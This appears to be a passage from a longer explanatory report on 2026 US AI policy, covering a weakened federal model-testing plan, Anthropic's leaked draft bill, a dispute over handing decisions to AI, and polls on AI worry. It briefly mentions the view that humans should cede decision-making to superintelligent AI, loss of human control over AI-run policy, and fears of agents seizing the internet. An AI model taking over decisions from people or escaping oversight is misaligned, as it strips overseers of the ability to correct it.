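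Support for a slowdown crossed party lines. A Wallstreetcn headline from mid-September lists both Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as supporters. According to the same headline, Trump responded that the country could not hit the brakes and that a president with a high IQ was protection enough.

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal made the most detailed criticism of the accord. In the week after the signing, they wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and other officials that a "morally binding", industry-led agreement could not replace binding rules. They also described how the government had abandoned a stricter plan that spring.

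According to their letter, as Wallstreetcn reported it, the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan in May for the government to examine every frontier model for 60 days, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. Under the plan, a model finished on 1 June could not have gone on general release until mid-October.

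Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the plan became voluntary and narrower. Zuckerberg and Musk then reportedly took their concerns to Trump, and officials cut the testing window from 90 days to 30 before he signed the order in June. The senators asked for records of the companies' contacts with officials, and asked what the government's tests measure and what happens to a model that fails. They wanted answers by 19 October.

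Warren and Blumenthal took this history from press reports. If those reports are accurate, Anthropic's executives opposed compulsory government review only weeks before Amodei published his proposal for compulsory testing, which is awkward for the company. He might have objected to the length of the process or preferred outside evaluators to a government office. Still, a critic could reasonably ask why Anthropic resisted the first serious attempt at something its chief executive says the country needs.

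### Anthropic's draft bill

That question came up again on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would put the burden of proof on the government, unlike the aviation-style testing Amodei had proposed in June. If an evaluator found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, but that anyone who used it would need another year to build one, the danger could be catastrophic without being imminent, and a judge might have to allow the release.

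One argument for involving a court is that a government able to block any model on its own authority could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had spent the year in conflict with Trump's officials. But a court could supervise the government's decision under a lower standard than imminent catastrophe.

The draft also did not require evaluators to be licensed, so a company might choose one with little experience or a habit of leniency. The accord's rules on auditors had the same weakness. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Amodei had earlier opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

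The bill is evidence against the simplest version of the charge that Amodei exaggerates the danger to win heavy regulation, because a company with that aim would be unlikely to circulate a bill that safety advocates find too weak. It is also evidence that his public statements are a poor guide to the terms Anthropic will accept. Lobbyists often start with what they think can pass, so the draft's weakness may reflect what Congress would accept more than what Amodei believes.

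### The November argument about handing decisions to AI

In late November Amodei faced nearly the opposite accusation, that he and his company were too willing to trust AI. Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

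Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. In September Altman had been Amodei's most important ally on slowing down, while Meta had kept its distance, so the sides in this argument differed from the earlier alliances. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

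His distinction works well for the car. Lives depend on the software's decisions, but voters can still change the traffic laws and the owner can stop using the software. The distinction works less well for an AI that decides which patients a hospital treats first. Each decision is a task, but over a million patients the decisions amount to a policy, and the hospital's managers may no longer understand that policy well enough to change it.

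The Axios report is good evidence that some people at Anthropic hold the view, but weak evidence about Amodei, who denied it. The view doesn't conflict with his warnings, because someone can fear losing control of badly aligned AI and also think that people should rely on AI more once it is trustworthy. But it gives Anthropic's critics a fair reason to ask who would decide when AI had become trustworthy.

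Also on 25 November, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that leading Democrats were calling for new restrictions after Axios reported on internal safety alarms at frontier AI companies. Five days later Amodei published his second essay on pacing, which set out five kinds of regulation and described those Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some critics were more alarmed than Amodei, including Häggström, who thought Anthropic's own offer was far too small.

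### What the polls measured

On 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% thought development was too slow. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, since even a random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

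In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites that figure and compares five surveys. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, so that finding does not depend on one pollster's wording.

Citing a YouGov poll from the week of the lunch, Stan reported that, unlike Huang, the public had not adopted Trump's name for AI, "super intelligence".

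These polls measure how worried people are, which can differ from the actual risk. Most respondents have never seen an incident log or tested a frontier model, so their answers add almost nothing to the evidence on whether agents could seize the internet. The Quinnipiac figure also combines two levels of concern. Someone could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" whether they put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 1% or 50%.

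The AP-NORC result also does not show that 64% of Americans support a coordinated slowdown. Some may think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs, and others because a data centre has raised their electricity bill. They might disagree about the remedy, or oppose a plan that let the largest companies set the pace by agreement.

Huang has complained in public that Amodei frightens people, and the executives may have made the same complaint in private. The polls show that the public is frightened, but not that Amodei is the cause. By September Americans had also heard about OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, and many had read about layoffs that employers blamed on AI. A pollster could separate these influences by showing Amodei's warnings to a random half of a sample and a plain account of the same incidents to the other half, then comparing how worried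 the two groups were.
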